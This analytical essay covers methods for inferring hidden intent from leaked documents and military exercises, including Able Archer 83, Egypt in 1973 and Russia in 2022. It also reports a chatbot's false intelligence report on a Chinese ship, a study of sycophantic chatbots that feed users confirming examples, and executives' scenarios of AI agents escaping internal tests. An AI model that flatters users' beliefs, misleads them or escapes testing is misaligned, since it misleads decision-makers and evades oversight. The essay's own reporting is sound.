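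The last column has to separate "not found" from "no way of checking", because a missing indicator counts against the plan only if someone really searched for it. Grabo also warned against just counting the indicators. Two of the four are present here, but a careful company would produce both anyway, so outsiders have not yet seen the company do anything that only a company planning to leave would do.

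Writing the list first makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever turned up was sinister. It doesn't stop analysts from mistaking a rehearsal for the real thing, since a rehearsal can involve many of the same steps, as NATO's exercise Able Archer 83 did. Analysts also can't list steps they haven't imagined. If the company rented computing from a foreign cloud provider and left its own chips where they were, it could move its training runs without triggering any of the last three indicators.

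### Straws, hoops and smoking guns

Political scientists who study single cases, such as the causes of one war, use a method called process tracing, which sorts evidence by what its presence and its absence would each prove. It uses four tests that Stephen Van Evera named in his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). To test for a hidden plan, an analyst asks whether a real plan would almost certainly leave this evidence, and whether anything else could.

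A straw in the wind, such as a few job advertisements in Oslo, is somewhat more likely if there is a plan but is also common without one. A hoop test looks for something a plan can hardly do without, so failing the test nearly rules the plan out, while passing proves little. For example, an AI company can't train models abroad without a large supply of electricity there, but many companies that are staying already have one. Smoking-gun evidence, such as a board resolution to leave, hardly ever appears without a plan, though a real plan may well leave none that outsiders can find. Doubly decisive evidence would settle the question whether or not it was found. If the host country kept a public register of large new power users, with each tenant's name and switch-on date, checking it might be enough to settle the question.

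These labels are a rough version of Bayes' rule, which the table illustrates with invented figures. The last two columns give the probability of a hidden plan, given a starting probability of 10 per cent.

| Test and example | Present if there is a plan | Present if there is none | Probability if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind: job advertisements abroad | 40% | 25% | 15% | 8% |
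| Hoop: enough electricity abroad | 98% | 40% | 21% | 0.4% |
| Smoking gun: board resolution to leave | 30% | 0.1% | 97% | 7% |
| Doubly decisive: entry in the power register | 95% | 1% | 91% | 0.6% |

The relocation file is a weak hoop test. On the figures used earlier, finding one raises the probability only from 10 to 14 per cent, while a proper search with full access that found none would lower it to below 3 per cent. Outsiders with a leaked document usually have the less informative of these two results. They seldom have the access needed to run a hoop test, so courts and inspectors can clear a company more convincingly than journalists can.

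### What happened when analysts tried them

The best-known trial of Heuer's method involved 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in the method and then used it, while the rest worked however they liked. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the analysts' written working, and Mandel and colleagues examined their probability estimates from the same experiment.

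The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent) and how common each of 12 features, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe. They also knew which features the man had. Bayes' rule gives a 46 per cent chance that he came from the Conda, the second-largest tribe, and a 31 per cent chance that he came from the largest, the Dengo.

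| What the analysts did | Trained in the method | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Applied their scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |

Both the trained and untrained groups did little better than guessing, which would have been right a quarter of the time. The trained analysts paid more attention to which evidence was diagnostic, and Mandel and colleagues found that they were better at judging how useful the evidence was. But most of them ignored the base rates, and their probability estimates were slightly less accurate and less coherent than those of the untrained group.

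Defenders of the method have some grounds to object that twenty-five people per group is too few to detect a small benefit. The experimenters also gave everyone the full list of hypotheses, so the trial could not show whether the method helps people think of explanations they would have missed, which is perhaps its most plausible advantage. The information came from a man under truth serum, so it was all accurate. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias* instead starts from the normal conditions of real work, where evidence varies in availability, relevance and credibility.

 

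*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* points out that analysts have limited attention to give the evidence. A matrix might help more when the evidence is messy.

However, only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed Heuer's fifth step by ranking the tribes on inconsistent evidence alone. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) reports that participants weighing criminal evidence also failed to apply the method properly, and that neither group showed the expected bias towards guilt.

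Other trials have been no more encouraging. In a 2008 experiment by Lehner and others with 24 people, reviewed by Dhami and colleagues, the method reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, only among those with no experience of analysis. Martha Whitesmith (2019) found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrives. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared it with a step-by-step version of Bayes' rule, and neither improved accuracy or helped people handle overlapping evidence, so knowing the rule may not be enough. Grabo's lists and the process-tracing tests seem to have had no comparable trial.

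Simple corrections made after the analysts had finished worked much better. Suppose a reader of the relocation file gives 50 per cent to a decided plan, 50 to a contingency plan and 30 to one author's idea. These add up to 130, so at least one is too high, and the smallest adjustment that brings the total to 100 gives 40, 40 and 20. Mandel and colleagues corrected each analyst's figures this way and then combined several analysts' figures. Together the two steps cut the average error by 61 per cent.

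The correction matters because people judge an explanation to be more probable when its parts are listed separately. In an earlier experiment by Mandel, the probabilities students gave to terrorism by Al Qaeda and to terrorism by anyone else added up to 2.4 times the probability they gave to terrorism as a whole. A report that lists "moving to Norway", "moving to the Gulf" and "moving to Canada" as separate possibilities will probably make a move seem more likely than one that groups all three together.

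Some training helps too. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which analysts reasoned better after learning to draw tree diagrams of counted cases, like the earlier example of 1,000 companies. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training, which included the use of base rates, improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence agencies.

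*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* disputes the common defence that an imperfect technique must be better than nothing. The evidence so far supports that criticism of Heuer's scoring rule. It applies less to his first two steps, which take little effort and make a reader write down the innocent explanations. A newsroom or regulator would probably do best to have several people list the explanations together, estimate the probabilities separately, and average their estimates. Averaging can't remove an error they all share, such as forgetting that a leaker chose which file to leak.

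### What "likely" means to the reader

An analyst who reaches a sound judgement still has to convey it clearly. In a 1951 estimate, American analysts described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, then the deputy head of the office that wrote the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

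Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysis, now fixes the meaning of such phrases.

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
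| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also tells analysts not to put a level of confidence and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. They are different, since an analyst can be highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads.

On this scale, a hidden plan is "very unlikely" given the relocation file alone (14 per cent) and "very likely" given both the file and the lease (81 per cent). But the second estimate ranges from 43 to 94 per cent depending on the prior, which covers four of the seven bands. Describing it with a single phrase would hide how much the prior matters.

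Readers mostly don't interpret the directive's phrases as it defines them. In an online study, Wintle and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements that used these phrases. Without a guide to the meanings, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32 per cent of the time. Putting the range in brackets after each phrase, as in "very likely (80 to 95 per cent)", raised this to 66 per cent, while a link to the full table or a pop-up note made little difference.

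### Which evidence leaders and agencies notice

Even a clear estimate may have little influence on the person who receives it. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives to study how governments judged their adversaries' intentions. She examined Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the views of the Soviet Union held by the Carter administration and the second-term Reagan administration.

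Yarhi-Milo found that political leaders and intelligence agencies attended to different things, a pattern she calls selective attention, whereas theories of costly signals predict that everyone should attend to the same informative acts. Leaders relied heavily on personal impressions from private meetings with the other side's leaders, and on whatever fitted their existing beliefs. Intelligence agencies relied on changes in the adversary's military forces, which they had the staff and expertise to count. Advisers in the same government could also interpret the same act in opposite ways, depending on their prior view of the adversary.

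If the same holds for AI, a senator who has had dinner with the company's chief executive will judge the relocation file by how sincere the executive seemed, while a technical regulator will judge it by how many chips the company could ship. Neither will look at what the board decided. The regulator would be substituting capability for intent, as Stech described, and the company could sway the senator by sending a charming executive. Yarhi-Milo studied three cases of great-power rivalry, so extending the finding to companies is a guess, but it suggests asking each adviser which evidence they used before asking what they concluded.

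### When the analyst is a language model

Intelligence agencies have started to give much of this work to AI. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it was offering OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks (Fortune, 2024). By 2026 more than 1.3 million people in the US Department of Defense had used its GenAI.mil platform, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*.

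*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes a report that circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. According to the report, components of a nuclear weapons programme were on a Chinese ship in the Middle East.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. According to the retelling in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, armed personnel planned to board the ship and military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation began, officials looked more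 closely at the intelligence, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false", and another said that it "almost started a war".

The account comes from four people CNN did not name, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. In the Hindustan Times version, the chatbot combined secret intercepts with public information, while in The Indian Express version, the analyst gave it a mixture of the two. If the chatbot combined them, the analyst may not have known which source supported the claim about the cargo.

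Even someone who trusted the chatbot had reason to doubt the report, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that one in 10,000 ships on that route carries parts for a nuclear weapon, and that the chatbot flags all of those ships but also 1 per cent of the others. Out of a million ships, it would flag 100 correctly and almost 10,000 wrongly, so a flagged ship would have about a 1 per cent chance of carrying such parts. For any very rare cargo, false alarms will outnumber real finds unless errors are rarer still.

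The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, but officials had to discover the chatbot's role themselves, which suggests that the report had not made it clear. A standard format makes a guess look as if it has passed the usual checks, so later readers could not tell that it was a guess. Someone could have run a simple hoop test by asking for the line of the manifest that named the cargo.

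Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate the incident, along with a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting system reportedly used outdated maps. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their view that no distributed intelligence report should contain AI-generated errors. That is demanding, since human-written reports contain errors too. The officials CNN spoke to identified a more practical problem, the lack of a single US government standard for checking AI output. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several of CNN's sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny.

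Experiments with members of the public help explain how a person can miss such an error. For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, published in January 2026, Shaw and Nave of the Wharton business school had people solve reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. These people were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender", and Defense One (2026) reported it as a warning for intelligence work.

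The same article covers a February 2026 Princeton paper by Batista and Griffiths on chatbots that agree too readily. In their experiment, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about number sequences by testing examples. An ordinary chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted the rule the person already had in mind, so people grew more confident without getting closer to the answer. Those who saw random examples that fitted the true rule discovered it five times as often. The chatbot had much the same effect as a leaker who releases only the files that support one story, except that the person's own guess determined the selection.

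Help from a language model can also improve judgement. In a study of 991 people by Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), those who forecast real events with a model's help were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than those who had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. A model told to be overconfident and neglect base rates helped about as much as one told to forecast well, although a single unusual question affected this comparison. The models in the study were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the benefit today may well be larger. None of the three studies tested professional analysts on secret material, where a military may launch aircraft because of a mistaken report before anyone discovers the error.

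AI has made evidence easier to fake as well as to misread. In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026). Forging a relocation file with plausible cable routes once took an expert days, but a chatbot can now draft one in minutes. Detail is therefore even weaker evidence than before that a file is genuine, and the reader has to rely more on evidence a forger can't write, such as the landlord's confirmation that the company signed the lease.

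The Princeton result also applies to questioning a model about a genuine file. Asking whether the file shows that the company is leaving suggests an answer to the model. It is safer to write down one's own estimate first, then ask for the strongest case for each of the three explanations in separate conversations, and check every passage the model cites against the file.

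## When have military exercises been misread, and what gave the truth away?

Military exercises are a good test of these methods because we eventually learn whether an attack followed. They also pose the same problem as the relocation file. An army about to attack does many of the same things as one that is practising, so a realistic rehearsal shows that it can attack, but not whether it intends to. NATO practised a nuclear war in November 1983 with no intention of starting one, yet some Soviet units readied real nuclear weapons. Egypt in October 1973 and Russia in February 2022 said they were holding exercises, then attacked.

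### Able Archer 83

In Able Archer, a command-post exercise held every autumn, NATO rehearsed the procedure for releasing its nuclear weapons. Headquarters exchanged messages, and no troops fought. The exercise concluded Autumn Forge, a series of manoeuvres that brought thousands of American troops to Europe. In the 1983 scenario, as the historian Simon Miles describes it in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Soviet forces had already invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway when they crossed into West Germany on 4 November, using chemical weapons. NATO replied with chemical weapons, then with nuclear strikes on eastern European cities, and finally with an all-out attack.

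The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review for the White House, describes two ways the 1983 exercise differed from earlier ones. NATO tested new procedures for sending release orders to subordinate units. It also sent messages beforehand that moved its forces, on paper, from normal readiness through each stage of alert, whereas earlier exercises had begun with everyone at general alert. To anyone intercepting them, those messages would have sounded more like the start of a real war than the messages from other years.

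In February 1983 KGB headquarters told its stations in NATO countries to look for preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. It estimated that 7 to 10 days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision and the strike, and it named nuclear consultations among the allies as a probable sign. Stations had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. The programme was known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and its indicators included unusually full car parks in Washington, museums closing to evacuate their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock.

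Some of the indicators on the list occur in peacetime for innocent reasons, and Able Archer existed to rehearse the consultations, so nobody could use the indicators to tell a drill from an attack. The London station's political officers did not believe an attack was imminent but reported whatever matched the list. In March 1984 Moscow praised them for reporting a local campaign for blood donors.

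The Advisory Board called the scale of the Soviet military reaction to Able Archer 83 unparalleled. From 4 to 10 November, Soviet air units stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to delivery units. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, a reposted Washington Post article, reports that fighter-bombers in East Germany were loaded with nuclear bombs and on 24-hour alert.

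Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness to match it. As he retired in 1989, he asked in a memo what might have happened if he had advised raising it. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified records, published the text after the State Department deleted it from an official history. Perroots reported that one Soviet air army's alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

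His memo prompted the Advisory Board's review. In its 1984 estimates, American intelligence had firmly rejected the idea that Soviet leaders feared an imminent war and called Soviet statements to that effect propaganda. After more than 75 interviews, the Advisory Board judged that conclusion far too confident. It had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, though it found it hard to gauge how worried they were and noted that American intelligence had detected no large-scale mobilisation.

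The Advisory Board also objected to how analysts had reasoned. They should have set out several explanations: Soviet propaganda against new American missiles, a Kremlin power struggle in which a foreign threat was useful, or real fear of a first strike. They should then have given each a probability and estimated the harm if the United States wrongly rejected it. An analyst in 1984 could reasonably have thought real fear the least likely and still advised caution, like the regulator who sends inspectors at a 10 per cent probability. Perroots and his colleagues had no such guidance, and the Board thought they had acted correctly out of instinct.

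### The historians who doubt the war scare

Miles argues that Soviet leaders never thought Able Archer might be an attack, and he cites Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny as fellow doubters. The claim that war was close depends heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He remembered a telegram of 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases, but nobody has found it in the archives. Four books published from 1988 onwards give versions of his account, and later authors cite those books. A reader who counts them as separate witnesses makes the mistake that Enke and Zimmermann measured. The evidence of the air alert came from intercepts and doesn't depend on Gordievsky.

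The Warsaw Pact also knew a great deal about the exercise. An East German military report described the script in advance, explaining that the nuclear phase served the exercise's objectives and did not reflect NATO's view of the world situation. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release circuits and believed they would recognise a real order. The Pershing 1a missiles that NATO moved for the exercise could not reach Moscow from West Germany. RYaN was still a research project, and its designers did not settle its list of 292 indicators until 1986.

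Miles also points out that the Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September. At its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business.

Sources disagree about when the Soviet alert ended, which affects how likely it is that Soviet commanders were frightened. Miles writes that it ended on 9 November, the day the scenario turned nuclear, when frightened commanders would surely have kept it going. The Advisory Board says only that it had evidently ended by 11 November, when the exercise finished, which would fit fear much better. The dates of the exercise are also uncertain. A British intelligence report gives 2 to 11 November and the Advisory Board gives 7 to 11, while Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) cites a US Air Force report to dispute the longer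 range.

Both sides may be largely right, because they are describing different people. There is good evidence that air commanders in Poland and East Germany prepared for nuclear war, and very little that the Politburo expected one. A confidential Soviet military article of February 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive, said that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from actual preparation for large-scale aggression. The article asked officers to be vigilant, but that does not prove anyone panicked. The sceptics' case is also incomplete, because most of the relevant Soviet archives remain closed and retired generals have reason to deny that they nearly started a nuclear war.

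No one disputes NATO's intent, and the East German officers who called Able Archer a drill were right. The script alone should not have convinced them, because an attacker would have written one too. The better evidence was that a well-placed spy found no hidden plan behind the script and that no release order came over the circuits.

### Egypt, October 1973

Egypt held manoeuvres west of the Suez Canal every autumn and announced the 1973 ones well in advance. It used them as cover to assemble five infantry divisions, which crossed the canal on 6 October, the day before the manoeuvres were due to end, while Syria attacked in the north. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* identifies the exercise as Tahrir 41, which began on 1 October.

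Egypt told very few people that its October 1973 exercise was cover for an attack on Israel. Division commanders learned the date on 3 October and platoon commanders only six hours before the attack, so until then an Israeli spy among the junior officers could have honestly reported that this was a drill. On 4 October the government announced that it was demobilising 20,000 troops, and it made a show of giving soldiers leave for the pilgrimage to Mecca. On the morning of the attack, soldiers posed as fishermen along the Suez Canal.

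| What observers could see | Would a drill produce it? | Would an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Large convoys arriving at the canal | Yes, every autumn | Yes |
| Reservists called up over Cairo Radio | Yes | Yes |
| Sand ramparts rising daily, with descents for rubber boats at dozens of points | Some of it, to practise a crossing | Yes |
| Changes in how the army protected its communications | Much less often | Yes |
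| A foreign power worried about its citizens in Egypt | Hardly ever | Yes, if it had been warned |
| Demobilisation and pilgrimage leave | Yes | Only as deception |

American and Israeli analysts had much of this evidence and more. In mid-September a CIA source described a joint Egyptian and Syrian operation for which forces would move "under the guise of training", according to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013). Another report, on 29 September, set out the Syrian plan division by division. In a memorandum on 4 October, American intelligence analysts still considered major hostilities unlikely. WMRA (2013), a radio station, quotes a CIA bulletin, issued hours before the crossing, in which analysts described the Egyptian exercise as perhaps larger and more realistic than previous ones but saw no preparations for an offensive.

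American analysts misread the manoeuvres partly because President Sadat had threatened war several times in two years without starting one, and similar manoeuvres had ended without an attack. They also trusted Israel to know when it was in danger. Above all, they assumed that Sadat would not begin a war he expected to lose. He did expect to lose militarily, or at least not to win, but he thought that taking a strip of land across the Suez Canal would bring in the great powers and break a diplomatic deadlock.

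The earlier false alarms gave less reason to dismiss the October warnings than they seemed to. ICT's *The Mossad Did Its Part*, by an officer who became the Mossad's chief operations officer in June 1973, describes three waves of warnings and notes that the agency received few reports of front-line preparations in the spring. In October the preparations were visible from the Israeli bank of the Suez Canal. The Forward's *In the Trenches Panic and Disillusionment* recounts that General Albert Mendler, who commanded the only armoured division in Sinai, thought they pointed to war, while Military Intelligence attributed them to the exercise.

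The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government, had correctly concluded by September at the latest that Egypt would attack in early October, according to *NSA Was Right* (Keeley, 2023). Its linguists and technicians worked with Egyptian signals every day and knew what an ordinary exercise sounded like. The CIA's analysts also knew about the changes in communications security, but thought they were part of the exercise. They were receiving about 200 NSA reports a week on the preparations, more than most had time to read. Two days before the war, the NSA took the unusual step of sending a young officer to brief them in person, but she failed to persuade them. This account warrants some caution because Keeley relies mainly on the NSA's own histories, and almost all the original reports are still secret.

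Israel's assessment failed within Military Intelligence itself. By 5 October, five of the agency's six senior analysts covering Egypt and Syria thought war certain or highly likely, but the leaders who read its reports did not know this. Uri Bar-Joseph, a political scientist interviewed by Israel Hayom, blames the leaders' certainty that they would have at least 48 hours' warning. They were reassured when no warning came, although this meant only that their sources had not yet delivered one.

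According to a document in the Israel State Archives, Israel's best Egyptian source said on the eve of the attack that the chance of war on 6 October was 99 per cent. He left 1 per cent because Sadat could still change his mind at the last moment. He also reported that 12 fighter pilots were training in the Soviet Union and that Sadat had refused his air force commander's request to bring them home. By refusing, Sadat made sure that nobody would see a recall of officers from abroad, which would have been an excellent indicator of war.

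One clue was how the Egyptians trained to breach the huge sand wall along the canal. Israeli planners relied on the wall to slow an attack, because opening a gap with explosives and a bulldozer took five or six hours. The Egyptians bought 450 water pumps and found they could wash a gap open in two hours. They used the pumps in their exercises, but the Israelis apparently missed what this meant. They could have learned from the exercises that their timetable was wrong, whether or not Egypt was planning an attack.

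### Russia and Belarus, February 2022

Russia and Belarus announced a joint exercise, Allied Resolve, for 10 to 20 February 2022. NATO expected about 30,000 Russian combat troops in Belarus, while other Russian forces gathered along Ukraine's eastern border and in Crimea. Russia said the troops would all go home and that it had no plan to invade. It invaded Ukraine on 24 February, partly from Belarus.

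Tanks on trains, missile launchers and field camps were consistent with both explanations. Russia had massed a similar force in the spring of 2021 and then announced a withdrawal, which made a second bluff believable. On 15 February it said that some units were returning to base. Three days later President Putin ordered reservists to report for training, as he did every year.

Other signs made much less sense as training. On 28 January Reuters, citing three American officials, reported that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border. An army can practise treating casualties with actors and painted wounds, whereas refrigerated red blood cells last only about six weeks and hospitals elsewhere need them. The KGB's 1984 report on blood donors in Britain was worthless because civilian hospitals always need donors, but an army that ships blood to a border probably expects real wounds. At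 the time, though, outsiders had only the American officials' word for the Russian shipment, and a Ukrainian deputy defence minister denied the report.

The composition of the force was another clue. On 18 February the American ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe estimated that 169,000 to 190,000 personnel were in and near Ukraine. His figure included Russian-backed separatists and units of the Russian National Guard, whose job is to control civilians and who would be useful in an occupied city. American officials said the force had grown by about 7,000 after the announced withdrawal. On 20 February, when Allied Resolve should have ended, Belarus announced that the exercise would continue.

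Call-ups were misleading in both wars, though many people would rank them high as an indicator. Egypt called up reservists openly and passed it off as routine. Russia invaded without a general mobilisation and called up 300,000 reservists only in September 2022, after the invasion had gone badly. An observer who assumed that an invasion required mobilisation would have concluded that Russia was bluffing.

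The American and British governments correctly judged that Russia would invade Ukraine and said so in public. French intelligence did not expect a full invasion. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later told Le Monde that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost but, as with Sadat, wrongly assumed that the other side had weighed it the same way and reached the same conclusion. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

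This success is weaker evidence for the value of physical signs than it seems, because the Americans also had secret intelligence about Russian plans, which they could not fully share with their allies. Satellite photographs of tanks and tents were available to everyone, and governments that looked at much the same pictures came to opposite conclusions.

### The Russian naval files

A leaked wargame shows what its designers wanted officers to practise, and it may or may not show what their government would do. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported on 29 secret Russian military files, dating from 2008 to 2014, that included wargame scenarios and training presentations for naval officers. They set out conditions for a possible nuclear response:

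- the loss of 20 per cent of Russia's ballistic missile submarines
- the loss of 30 per cent of its nuclear-powered attack submarines
- the loss of three or more cruisers
- the loss of three airfields
- simultaneous hits on a main and a reserve coastal command centre

Another presentation listed an enemy landing on Russian territory. In one scenario Russia used tactical nuclear weapons to stop a Chinese invasion.

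These thresholds look lower than the one in Russia's published doctrine at the time, which allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only if the very existence of the state was in danger. Alexander Gabuev, director of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, told the newspaper that the operational threshold appeared to be quite low if conventional means could not achieve the desired result. The Kremlin's spokesman doubted that the files were authentic.

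Specialists who take the files as evidence of policy argue that armed forces train officers for what they would have to do in a war, since a navy that taught its captains the wrong conditions would have trouble when one came. They also argue that the numbers are oddly precise for decoration, and that classified slides, unlike published doctrine, are not partly meant as a message to foreigners.

However, a wargame meant to practise nuclear decisions has to reach the point of nuclear use, or the officers don't get to practise them. Able Archer reached it every year, and a Soviet reader who took its script for NATO policy would have believed that NATO planned to destroy eastern European cities within days of a conventional attack. A scenario writer may also pick 20 per cent because the umpires need a number. In Russia the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and a staff officer's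 slide does not bind him. Outsiders also can't tell how many less alarming files the leaker left out.

The war in Ukraine has since partly tested these conditions. Ukrainian missiles sank the cruiser Moskva in April 2022, Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and Ukrainian drones attacked several air bases on one day in June 2025, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. This is strong evidence that the conditions were not automatic triggers, but weak evidence that they were not points at which commanders would raise the question of using nuclear weapons, particularly since they were written with a much stronger enemy in mind. In November 2024 Russia widened its published doctrine to cover conventional attacks that critically threaten its sovereignty or territorial integrity. This brought the public wording closer to the training slides, though the war may explain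 the change better than any older secret policy.

The dispute is about where the numbers came from. If the same percentages appeared in operational orders, or in files from separate commands that had not copied each other, they probably reflected policy. If they changed from one exercise to the next, the scenario writers probably made them up.

### Which signs separated rehearsal from attack

The most useful signs were preparations that a drill doesn't need, such as stocking perishable blood, and changes from how the same army had run the same exercise before; size and realism were poor guides in all three exercises. The National Security Agency could detect a change in Egypt's 1973 exercise because its staff had listened to so many ordinary ones. People who privately expect a war also try to protect themselves and their families. The Soviet Union, which had learned of the coming attack,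 began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt about two days before it. For the relocation file, the equivalent would be engineers enrolling their children in schools in Oslo.

Such signs show that an organisation is seriously preparing to act, but not that it has decided to. Sadat could have called off the attack on the last evening, even though the ramparts and boats were real. Some of the most telling signs also appear only in the last few days, because an army that wants surprise delays them as long as it can. Israel's plans assumed two days to mobilise its reserves, so even a perfect indicator would have been of little use if it appeared on the morning of the attack.

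Armies can also manipulate indicators they know about, as bluffing companies can with job advertisements. Sadat did so by leaving his pilots abroad. A government that has read about the blood supplies of 2022 could move blood to the border as a bluff, or hide a real attack by storing the blood further back and flying it in at the last moment.

Famous cases are also a biased sample. Historians study the exercises that hid an attack or nearly caused one, and hardly anyone studies the hundreds that ended peacefully. Suppose that 5 out of 500 large exercises near a tense border covered real attacks, and that all five attackers had moved blood supplies forward. A historian who studied only those five would call this a perfect indicator. But if 1 per cent of the ordinary exercises had done the same, forward blood supplies would have accompanied a real attack only about half the time, and if 10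 per cent had, about one time in eleven. To find the actual figure, researchers would have to go through the records of the ordinary exercises, including whatever Egypt did with its boats and ramparts in the autumns before 1973.

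## What does an AI crisis exercise reveal about those who run it?

Outsiders know less about the AI companies' own exercises than the Warsaw Pact knew about Able Archer 83. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published on the news site Axios on 9 October, Curi (2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow an AI catastrophe. The scenarios focused more on the public and political revolt afterwards than on the catastrophe itself.

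The executives thought the trigger would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or power and water. It could start with a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests, or with a person misusing a model already on the market. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain from the November midterm elections and move fast to shut AI down. They also thought an ageing Congress might lack the expertise to respond, that a slowdown could hurt an economy tied to AI construction, and that nobody could recall models already downloaded. The executives knew no regulation could pass at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws that leaders would turn to after a first disaster.

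Curi names no executive who took part and cites no document. The story doesn't say how many exercises there were, when they took place, who played or whether the companies rehearsed together. An OpenAI spokesperson said on the record that the company runs "preparedness exercises", in which teams discuss a range of scenarios that it doesn't treat as inevitable. This describes a tabletop exercise, but neither confirms nor denies the part about a revolt. Anthropic declined to comment.

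### One story, eight retellings

Other outlets soon rewrote the story, and most made it more alarming. In *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, Wilkins (2026) called the discussions "Pentagon-style" war games and wrote that executives were starting to work out standard operating procedures. Curi had mentioned the Pentagon's wargames only as a comparison and did not mention any procedures. Wilkins also linked the story to earlier reports that Anthropic was tracking anti-AI protest movements.

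Dnes.bg's Bulgarian article *Създателите на ИИ се готвят за катастрофално събитие в следващите 12 месеца* changed "privately" to "secretly" and reported that Democrats had already made gains that the planners had only assumed. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* attributes attacks on two South Korean banks to rogue AI agents, whereas Curi had described a human hacker who used AI tools. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* describes the people building AI as preparing for it "to go badly wrong, very soon".

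Curi wrote that the planning "focuses mainly on racing to educate members of Congress", an ambiguous phrase that two news outlets interpreted differently. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026) describes the companies as already briefing lawmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* describes them as rehearsing how to brief lawmakers after an incident. The difference matters because briefings already under way have staff and a budget, while briefings to be held after an incident are a contingency plan.

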